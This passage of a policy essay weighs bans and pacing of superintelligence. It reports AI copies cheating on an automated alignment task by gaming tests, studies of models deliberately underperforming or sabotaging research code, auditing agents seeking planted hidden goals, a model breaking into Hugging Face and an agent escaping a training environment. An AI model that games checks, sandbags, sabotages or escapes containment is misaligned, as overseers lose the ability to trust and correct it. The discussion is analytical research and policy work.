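The steps between models may also be getting bigger. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked at how well 13 OpenAI models predicted a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A method that worked when each model predicted text only slightly better than the last might not work at the new speed.

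### How AI would do the research

If capability is speeding up because AI does more of the work, safety research might speed up for the same reason. An AI-run research programme would work roughly like this:

1. People choose a problem and a way to score solutions.
2. Many copies of a model propose ideas, write code, run experiments and read each other's results.
3. People, helped by other models, check the best results for mistakes, cheating and sabotage.
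4. The developer uses whatever survives to train and monitor its next model.
5. That model, which should be more capable and better aligned, takes over the research.

Under this plan, people have to align only the first model that is good enough to help, rather than work out for themselves how to align a superintelligence. The chain resembles nested oversight and has the same weakness, since a mistake people miss at step 3 gets built into the model that does the next round of research.

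Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) comes close to a full test of steps 1 to 4. It used a problem OpenAI had studied in 2023, in which a strong model learns from a weak model's faulty labels. Two human researchers spent seven days on it and recovered 23% of the gap between the weak model's score and the strong model's best possible score. Anthropic then gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a place to run code, a shared forum for their findings, and a server that scored each attempt. The copies recovered 97% of the gap in five days, or about 800 hours of combined work. If the weak model scored 60% and the strong model could have scored 90%, the human method would reach about 67% and the AI method about 89%. The AI work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

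The winning method recovered 94% of the gap on a new set of mathematics problems, but only 47% on coding. It made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's real training system. Some of the copies also cheated. One had the strong model ignore the teacher and pick the most common answer to each mathematics problem, because that answer was usually right. Another ran programs against tests to find out which were correct.

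Claude Opus 4.6 is well behind the best models of December 2026, so the disappointing result on Sonnet 4 may already be out of date. The cheating is harder to dismiss. The researchers could recognise it, and calculate the 97% score, because they had chosen a problem whose right answers they knew, but nobody knows the right answers for aligning a superintelligence.

AI can also take over some of the checking. In 2025 Anthropic built agents to investigate other models and tried one on a model that its researchers had secretly trained to pursue an odd goal. A single investigation found the goal 13% of the time, and the rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. Companies can increase auditing by running more copies of an agent, which supports the optimists, though people had planted the goal in this test and could describe it.

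### Research that people cannot check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers whether handing this research to AIs could work. He thinks the plan matters enormously and has a real chance of success, but sees several ways it could fail. People might be unable to tell good research from bad, the AIs doing the research might deliberately work against them, or developers might not give the work enough time and computing power before capabilities advance further.

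Some of the research is harder to judge than the rest. In empirical work, an AI proposes a training method and somebody tests whether it improves a metric. Conceptual work includes choosing the metric, or deciding whether a model that behaves well in tests would still do so once it had real power. No experiment settles such questions directly, and experts who have spent years on them still disagree. A model trained to satisfy human reviewers could therefore learn to write conceptual research that they find brilliant even when it is wrong, without any intent to deceive them.

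Carlsmith hopes developers can first automate the empirical work, which people can check reasonably well, and use it to get better at detecting dishonest models and at training models to reason well where people can't follow. They would rely on AI for the conceptual work only after that. They could also practise on questions whose answers people know but the AI doesn't, and see whether its arguments lead to the right answers.

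This is a sensible plan, and much better than asking a model for a theory of alignment and trusting the answer. It still depends on generalisation from questions people can mark to questions they can't, which nobody can test directly.

Deliberate sabotage makes even the empirical work harder to check. *ASMR-Bench* (2026), a test from Redwood Research, made versions of nine machine-learning projects in which a subtle flaw in the code changed the results. For example, a saboteur might alter the training data while leaving the method described in the paper unchanged. The best auditor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated a sabotaged project as more suspicious than an honest one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its first suggested repair was right 42% of the time, and people with AI help also struggled.

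A model could also deliberately do poor safety research. In 2025, AISI tested whether such underperformance could be detected, using a game in which one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team tried to identify the underperforming ones. The second team couldn't do so reliably. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden ability, but it also improved some of the other models, which made them look as if they had been underperforming deliberately.

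Both tests were hard for the auditors because people designed the sabotage and the auditors often had no second version for comparison. A real developer could have three different models independently repeat an important experiment. That would catch most accidents and sabotage by a single model, but not by several models with the same goal.

This problem is smaller when AI developers automate capability research. If an AI claims to have made training more efficient, developers can test the claim by training a model. So AI is likely to speed up capability research more than safety research, unless developers assign more of its time to safety.

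### Two lines on a graph

A simple model helps show what the two sides disagree about. Its numbers are invented, and real capability and safety don't lie on a single scale.

Suppose the best system's capability is 100 and rises 14 points a year, reaching 100 + 14*t* after *t* years. Suppose also that the highest level at which developers can show that their safeguards are adequate is 120 and rises 6 points a year, reaching 120 + 6*t*. The two levels are equal when 14*t* − 6*t* = 20, after 2.5 years, at 135. From then on, a developer that waits for its safeguards can advance only 6 points a year.

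If superintelligence begins at a capability level of 200, a developer that never waits for its safeguards to catch up reaches it in just over 7 years, when those safeguards are good enough only for a system at 163. A developer that waits takes 13 years and 4 months.

AI-run research changes the slopes, and its effect depends on how developers divide it:

| What AI does to research | Capability, points a year | Safeguards, points a year | Years until the lines meet |
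|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Doubles the speed of both | 28 | 12 | 1.25 |
| Doubles capability, quadruples safeguards | 28 | 24 | 5 |
| Doubles safeguards only | 14 | 12 | 10 |

If AI doubles the speed of both safety and capability research, developers run out of adequate safeguards in half the time. The claim that AI will do the safety research is therefore reassuring only from a developer that intends to use AI mainly for safety research, or to wait when capability catches up with its safeguards.

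In this model, a prohibition would be right if the safeguard line stopped rising too soon. Suppose it stops at 160, perhaps because people can no longer judge the research. Waiting would then never make it safe to build a system at 200, so the rule at the top rung should forbid it. If the line keeps rising, a ban that is never lifted would eventually forbid building a safe system.

In principle, a developer that waited faithfully would stop at 160 without any law. The law matters if the developer wrongly thinks the line is still rising, or finds it convenient to think so. The argument therefore depends heavily on Premise 4, even in the case most favourable to a ban.

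A ban's effect on safeguards also depends on the capability level at which it applies. If safety researchers learn mainly from capable models, a ban that applied only near 200 would leave them plenty to study. A cap far below today's models, like the one in the MIRI researchers' draft treaty, might halt progress on safeguards as well as on capability. People could keep studying existing models under that treaty, but not the slightly stronger ones that the optimists' method relies on.

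Nobody knows whether the real line has a ceiling, but the incidents of 2026 suggest that, for some abilities, capability has already passed the safeguards developers were actually using. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

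### Slowing capability down on purpose

Pacing means slowing capability gains so that developers can build and check safeguards first. In the autumn of 2026, much of the industry's leadership came to support some version of pacing. Newton (2026) reported in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that by October, a limit on how smart a model may be was a main topic at The Curve, an annual conference of AI executives, officials and nonprofits.

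Amodei's September essay gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI has begun to help build the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand it. The other is the Hugging Face incident, which Amodei asks every company to treat as its own. The essay proposes three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once.
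- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help to be legal.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. In the two-line model, holding capability still for a year would add 6 points to the margin. Amodei doesn't want capability to stand still, though, and defines pacing as something short of halting training or technical progress.

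In the sequel, published in November, Amodei outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and pacing of frontier development in general. The speed limit might require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

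In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before moving past each threshold.

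OpenAI reasons that even if a superintelligence were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Anthony Aguirre makes a similar argument about a faithful adviser who thinks too fast. He concludes that people should stop before superintelligence, while OpenAI concludes that they should approach it slowly and decide along the way how far to go.

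Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's plan doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obey it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't. OpenAI does say that passing this limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Models have been getting harder to monitor, so a strict version of that test might stop developers quite soon, though a lenient one might never stop them.

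The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, has the most ambitious plan. According to Axios' *First look*, the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a deal among the major powers, with a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Several companies in several countries would scale up slowly, over perhaps a decade instead of a year. They would publish everything except their model weights so that outsiders could check their work. Six people wrote the plan, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI.

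That puts them between the two camps. Like the critics, they are alarmed and want an international agreement. But they don't think people can avoid superintelligence forever, so they want to use the years before it arrives to solve the problems it will bring. Their plan might look much the same as a temporary prohibition in 2030.

### Perplexity as a limit

Limiting capability requires a way to measure it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed using perplexity, and he published OpenAI's own scores to get other developers to publish theirs. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone.

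To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigns to each actual next word. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/n). For two words with probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16, the product is 1/64, its square root is 1/8, and the perplexity is 8. A model can lower its score only by predicting better, which in practice takes knowledge and reasoning as well as grammar.

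The limits on computing in *Keep the Future Human* and the MIRI draft get weaker as training becomes more efficient. A cap on perplexity has the advantage of applying to the result of pretraining, however efficient the process was.

Perplexity's main drawback is that it measures only pretraining, so it misses the gains from later training to solve problems, write code and behave well. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, gives an example. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although almost three years separate them. A cap set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until late 2025, including its first reasoning models.

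In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress such a cap would still allow. Ivanov measured the perplexity of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, then fitted a formula that uses base-model perplexity and release date to predict the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points a year. That is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models overall.

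In the two-line model, a perplexity cap that cut capability growth from 14 points a year to 52% of that rate, or about 7.3, would still leave it slightly faster than safeguard growth, at 6. The lines would meet after almost 16 years instead of 2.5. At the optimistic end of Ivanov's range they would never meet, and at the pessimistic end they would meet in under four and a half years. So a cap that roughly halves the rate of progress could help a great deal or fairly little, depending on a number that nobody has measured well.

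Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models. The result might also underestimate what would happen under a cap, because developers that couldn't improve pretraining would move their best people and most of their computing power into everything else.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project write that today's pretrained models may already be good enough that further training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build even smarter systems despite the limit on pre-training perplexity.

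A company could cheat by making a capable model score badly on perplexity. For example, a model that never uses the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite however capable it is. An auditor would spot that trick, but there are subtler ones, and some training changes made for legitimate reasons would also distort the score.

The cap would also let unused progress build up. Researchers would keep finding better training methods while the cap stopped their companies from applying them. If someone raised the cap, broke it or stole the methods, capability could jump by several years' worth of progress at once. For people who rely on small steps, this may be the most serious objection. Larsen and colleagues would also limit research on pretraining methods, which brings their proposal closer to the MIRI draft.

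They support the proposal anyway, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think even a temporary slowdown now would help, and that developers could improve the standard once they had one.

Pachocki also acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between developers, that nobody knows how low perplexity can go, and that a score doesn't show what a model can do. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could make the scores comparable fairly easily by testing every company's models on the same text. Linking scores to abilities is harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A regulator could choose a score that slowed everyone down, but could not claim that models become dangerous at that point.

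Anthropic answered within two weeks. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and offered to work on shared measures, but he argued that a complete pacing system would have to make up for the drawbacks of relying on pretraining scores. It is a good sign that two rivals have published numbers they would normally keep secret, though neither has yet agreed to a limit.

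### What developers did at their highest thresholds

Developers' actions are the obvious test of premise 4, which is about them judging their own safeguards under competitive pressure. In 2026 OpenAI reached the highest level on its own capability scale for the first time.

OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified matching safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it was still testing. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that every earlier model had been at High or below. OpenAI isolated its test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all of Astra's agentic work. It paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements, according to Muncaster (2026) in *OpenAI Pauses Some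 Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, but work that did meet them could continue.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. By then it had paused one kind of training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. Constantin reported that the company's new monitoring, meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, used about 20% extra computing. OpenAI made this monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. That is a lot of extra computing for a company short of it, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers only pretend to care about safety.

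Two days later, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) highlighted a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models had reached dangerous thresholds. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and set out the safeguards it considered sufficient.

The most serious rule in OpenAI's framework produced a partial pause. Within 25 days of the first announcement, the company had decided what the rule required and that it had complied. OpenAI could fairly say that in August it only suspected Astra was Critical, so the full halt didn't yet apply, and that it acted early out of caution. It also improved its security considerably. But it wrote the standard and judged the result itself while holding a finished model that it wanted to sell. The safeguards may still be adequate, but OpenAI's own assessment doesn't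 prove it.

Better evidence of restraint came in the following months. In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no incident had forced it to. Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

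These decisions refute the simplest version of premise 4, that competitive pressure always outweighs other concerns. A company that cared only about keeping its lead would have released GPT-6.1 Astra.

These delays are weaker evidence that developers would hold back for as long as safety required. They lasted weeks or a few months, while a safeguard that needed new science might take years. AI Futures Project forecasters estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The leading rivals were also slowing down at about the same time, so a company that held back lost less ground than it would have if the others had kept going.

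In February 2026, Time magazine reported that Anthropic had dropped an earlier promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. Anthropic argued that stopping alone while competitors went ahead would not make anyone safer. The argument is reasonable, but it reflects the pressure that premise 4 describes, and Anthropic yielded to that pressure nine months before deciding to delay its next model.

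Critics disagree about how to interpret the restraint. John Strand, who owns a security company, told Muncaster that AI developers "have demonstrated again and again" that nobody can assume they will do the right thing unsupervised. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts much of Amodei's diagnosis but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself, particularly when the proposal comes from the company that is winning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but considers even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate" for what is coming and thinks a race in which everyone copied it would still end badly.

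The companies now largely concede the point about competitive pressure. OpenAI wants shared standards because a careful developer would otherwise fall behind, and Amodei wants a law that would let the government block risky training. Such a law would work much like licensing, which addresses premise 4 but not premise 3.

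## The costs of a prohibition and whether it could be enforced

A prohibition would take the decision away from developers and stop them from learning by trial and error on a superintelligence. But it could also lead to more deaths than it prevents, or leave superintelligence to whoever ignores the ban. In either case, going ahead with inadequate safeguards might do less harm than a ban.

### The people who would die waiting

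Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did much to make the dangers of superintelligence widely known, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that long delays are usually a mistake. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, whereas critics often compare AI development to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

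The simplest version of the argument compares building a superintelligence now with never building one. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they would live about another 1,400 years on average. If it also had a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, their expected remaining life would be (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years if *x* is below about 97%.

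That limit is lower if the medical benefits are smaller. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the comparison would be between (1 − *x*) × 60 years and 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. That is still well above the 5 to 10% that surveyed AI researchers typically gave. To justify permanent bans like those in the American and British bills, supporters therefore need either a very high estimate of the danger or a reason to care about more than the life expectancy of people now alive.

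A temporary ban is easier to defend. In Bostrom's later models, people choose when to launch the AI, and waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety research saves more people, on average, than die during that year. The best delay is short if safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and usually short if research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Long delays make sense only if the risk starts high and falls at a moderate rate. Otherwise, the best delay is usually a few years at most.

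Bostrom would also develop the system quickly and put most of the delay between finishing it and fully deploying it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to speed up greatly once people have a finished system to study, then slow down again within a year or two. His advice conflicts with a cap far below today's models. It also depends on people being able to study the finished system safely, which contradicts premise 3.

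Bostrom's basic timing model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, or 2.5%. In reality, about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, since 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year. The real rate is lower than the model's because most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now.

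The difference has a large effect on the result. Bostrom's formula amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the rate after it, and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk halves every ten years, so that *r* is about 0.07. With a death rate of 2.5%, people should launch when the risk reaches 26%. With a death rate of 0.8%, they should wait until it reaches 9%. If the risk starts at 20%, they would launch today in the first case and in about 11 years in the second. (The second figure should be slightly lower, because the people now alive will get older.)

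### What decides a ten-year wait

Suppose waiting ten years would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. The loss from waiting depends mainly on whose lives count.

If everyone who might ever live counts, ten years is a tiny part of the future. Delay then matters mainly because something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, might destroy humanity when a superintelligence could have prevented it. If each year of delay loses 0.1% of all future value, ten years lose 1%, and waiting is clearly the better choice.

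If only people now alive count, and superintelligence would end the deaths that now occur at about 0.8% a year, then about 8% of them would die during a ten-year delay. On these assumptions, going ahead is better because the expected share of deaths is lower, at 5%.

| Who counts | Assumption | Cost of waiting | Gain from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who might ever live | Delay costs 0.1% of future value a year | 1% | 5% | Wait |
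| Everyone who might ever live | Delay costs 0.6% a year | 6% | 5% | Go ahead |
| People now alive | Superintelligence would prevent all deaths | 8% | 5% | Go ahead |
| People now alive | It would prevent only half of them | 4% | 5% | Wait |
| People now alive | The risk falls from 20% to 10% instead | 8% | 10% | Wait |
| People now alive | Five years are enough for the same safety gain | 4% | 5% | Wait |
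| People now alive | Ten years cut the risk only from 10% to 8% | 8% | 2% | Go ahead |

In this example, going ahead is better if only people now alive count, but the margin is narrow, and any of three modest changes reverses the result. If future people count too, waiting is better, and that result is more robust, since the harm from delay would have to be more than five times as large before going ahead looked better. Both results assume that people use the time to make AI safer, and waiting gains nothing if safety research stalls during a ban.

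Counting future people also doesn't mean waiting until the risk is close to zero. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the one-off risk of launching AGI against the risk of other disasters while waiting. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care only about their own survival should accept an even larger risk.

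The assumption that superintelligence would prevent all deaths is too optimistic. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then years to reach most patients. A superintelligence's treatments would face some of the same delays, but in the basic model death rates fall on the day it launches. Narrower AI systems, which most of the proposed bans would allow, might also find some of the cures. Both points reduce the number of lives that would be lost because of a ban.

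In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations. Bostrom acknowledges the omission, and in a forum version of the paper he adds that the analysis of humanity's long-term survival "might never get done". Häggström replies that Bostrom is responsible for choosing which analysis to publish first, since policymakers may act on it. He also thinks most people would refuse a life of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He would want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built a superintelligence.

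Häggström is guessing about what people would accept, and someone with a fatal illness might answer differently. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from faster development and the least to lose, so a vote dominated by healthy people could deny them a cure. But the comparison with surgery fails on consent, because a patient with heart disease can accept a dangerous operation without endangering anyone else, whereas launching a superintelligence endangers everyone, including those who would rather wait.

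### How inspectors would catch a violation

A ten-year wait gains nothing if someone else builds a superintelligence in the fifth year. The MIRI researchers' draft treaty is the most detailed plan for preventing that. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, rely on the fact that training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Their inspectors would work in five ways:

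1. Find the chips that already exist. Governments would combine sales records, compulsory reports, data on electricity use, tips from whistleblowers, spying, and inspections of suspicious sites.
2. Follow new chips from the factory. This is easier because so few companies make them.
3. Watch what the chips do. Inspectors would have continuous access to monitored data centres, to check that the chips were running existing models and not training forbidden ones. Tamper-resistant devices in the chips might eventually do some of this work.
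4. Examine the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows. Developers could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.
5. Keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to interview and for whistleblowers to report on.

These methods are for secret violations. If a country openly refused to comply, the others would use export controls and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting its AI projects.

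The treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. An H100 performs up to about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. Sixteen of them would take about five years to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so clusters of that size pose little danger at first. With 5,000 hidden chips, a violator could reach the limit in under a week. Those chips would use about as much electricity as a medium-sized factory, so electricity records alone would probably not expose them. If the world had five million such chips, inspectors would only have to lose track of one in a thousand for 5,000 to go missing. Scher and colleagues accept that the number of missing chips matters, not the percentage, so they want governments to search for old chips as well as track new ones.

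### Why a limit on computing wears away

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the same ability would take 1/27 as much computing after three years, so the 16 chips that needed five years would need about two months. After five years, they would need about a week.

Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, on its own cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 7, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors could prepare for steady progress by lowering the computing limit every year, but they might not hear of a jump until someone had used it.

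Cheaper chips add to the problem. Suppose a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year as it did the year before. A training run that costs $10 million today would cost about $41,000 in five years because of better algorithms alone, and under $8,000 with cheaper chips as well. Tracking chips would keep people from freely buying large numbers of them, but it wouldn't stop home computers from getting faster.

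A limit on training runs also doesn't prevent some of the gains made after training. The treaty restricts further training, but it doesn't limit how much computing a permitted model may use for each answer. Ivanov's estimate of progress at a fixed perplexity suggests that these gains could be large.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as computing. If this slowed the improvement in algorithms from 3 times a year to 1.3 times, better algorithms would take about twelve and a half years, instead of three, to make up for a 27-fold loss of computing. But inspectors would find research much harder to detect than data centres. A researcher can have an idea at home and pass it on in conversation, and the necessary experiments may fit on a few unregistered chips. The restriction on research is probably the weakest part of the plan, although the computing limit needs it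 to remain useful.

Scher and colleagues discuss other weaknesses. Nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model needs, so their limits are cautious guesses. The treaty also leaves the chips in place so people can keep using current AI. But a country that expelled the inspectors and seized a site with 100,000 H100s could exceed the limit a hundredfold in about a month. If everyone destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would lose AI systems they already rely on.

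The treaty also has to start in time. Scher and colleagues designed it mainly to control training, and warn that governments would also have to control how people use models if one already exists that can do much of the work of AI research. They thought the treaty would be enough if governments adopted it in 2025. By late 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI. A treaty that let everyone keep such models and did little to control their use would probably no longer be enough.

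### Whether the United States and China would comply

The treaty needs both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up.

A calculation with invented values shows how likely inspectors would have to be to catch a secret project in order to deter it. Suppose a government values keeping to the treaty at 0, building a superintelligence before its rival at 1, a catastrophe at −4 and getting caught at −1. If it thinks its project has a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, an undetected attempt is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4, or 0.5. If inspectors catch the project with probability *d* before it succeeds, the attempt is worth 0.5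 × (1 − *d*) − *d*. This is negative when *d* is above one-third, so the government would do better to keep to the treaty.

So inspectors could deter this government while missing more than half of all violations. If the government put the risk of catastrophe at only 1%, inspectors would have to detect about 49% of violations to deter it. A reckless leader might ignore the calculation, and a single successful violation that went undetected would defeat the treaty.

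A government has less reason to keep to the treaty if it believes its rival is already cheating. Complying would no longer avoid the risk of catastrophe, since the rival's project creates that risk anyway, and would also mean losing the race. A mistaken suspicion could therefore do as much damage as real cheating, so governments need good ways to reassure each other.

Their public positions in the autumn of 2026 were far from any of this. In May, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, two years after the last one. On 3 September, Xiao argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. The Chinese government was less receptive when American executives called for a slowdown later that month. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering,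 confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo called for open and inclusive development.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. The White House announced these commitments as a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". But "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), so the title doesn't show that the two governments were negotiating over superintelligence as the proposed bans define it.

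*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reported that Trump intended to leave American regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi wanted AI to remain "under human control". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts welcomed the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. On 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Britain's ministers had already declined to support the Sobel bill.

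None of the three governments had endorsed a prohibition. The incident channel could still be a useful start, because it might stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack or a secret project. The staged version of the MIRI researchers' treaty begins with similar confidence-building measures. But sharing news of an accident is much easier than letting a rival's inspectors into a data centre, and the two governments had not publicly agreed to such inspections.

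### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that countries restrain one another with threats instead of relying on trust. If one country came close to AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks on its training runs, and as a last resort they could bomb its data centres. Since every country would expect this, none would try to race ahead. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear war.

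The main attraction of deterrence is that countries don't have to sign a treaty or admit a rival's inspectors. But each country would still have to know how close the others were to a dangerous system. That is harder to recognize than a nuclear launch, because an AI project gets more capable by degrees and its own developers may be unsure what it can do. Countries would also need a fairly clear idea of what would provoke an attack, so they would again face the problem of defining superintelligence. A country that mistook a harmless project for a dangerous one could start a war.

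Better algorithms weaken deterrence as well as treaties. A huge data centre is an easy target. But if equally capable models need only 1/27 as much computing after three years, a country could hide the work in several ordinary buildings. It could also keep copies of the weights elsewhere, so destroying the data centre might not destroy the model.

The threat is also aimed at a country that tries to get far ahead. Two countries that advanced at the same pace would have little reason to attack each other, and both could end up building a system that neither could control. Deterrence may therefore prevent one country from dominating the rest without preventing the catastrophe that supporters of a ban fear most. The MIRI researchers' treaty also ultimately allows force, but its inspectors would give governments better evidence first.

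### Who would hold power under a ban

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write America's AI Action Plan (Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*), is one of the best-known critics of the Statement on Superintelligence. According to *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, he called the Statement counterproductive and silly, and said that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". The Statement is a one-sentence appeal, so it can leave out measures such as inspectors, prison sentences or limits on research.

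According to the Marketing AI Institute's summary, Ball's central objection is that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe without building one. The Statement's conditions would therefore require an approved institution to build one while everyone else was forbidden to. That institution could end up with more power than any company has now.

Supporters of a ban could accept the first part of this argument, which is close to premise 3, and conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence. If they ever want to lift the ban, though, they face the difficulty Ball identifies. Scher and colleagues suggest a single, globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting their restrictions. Many governments could supervise that project, which is better than leaving it to one company, but they would have to agree on whom the finished system should obey.

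A ban would need policing, and Bostrom warns that a strong enforcement system could push the world towards totalitarianism. He also warns that a ban with an exemption for national security would move AI work into the military, where the public could see less of it and the emphasis might be on destructive uses.

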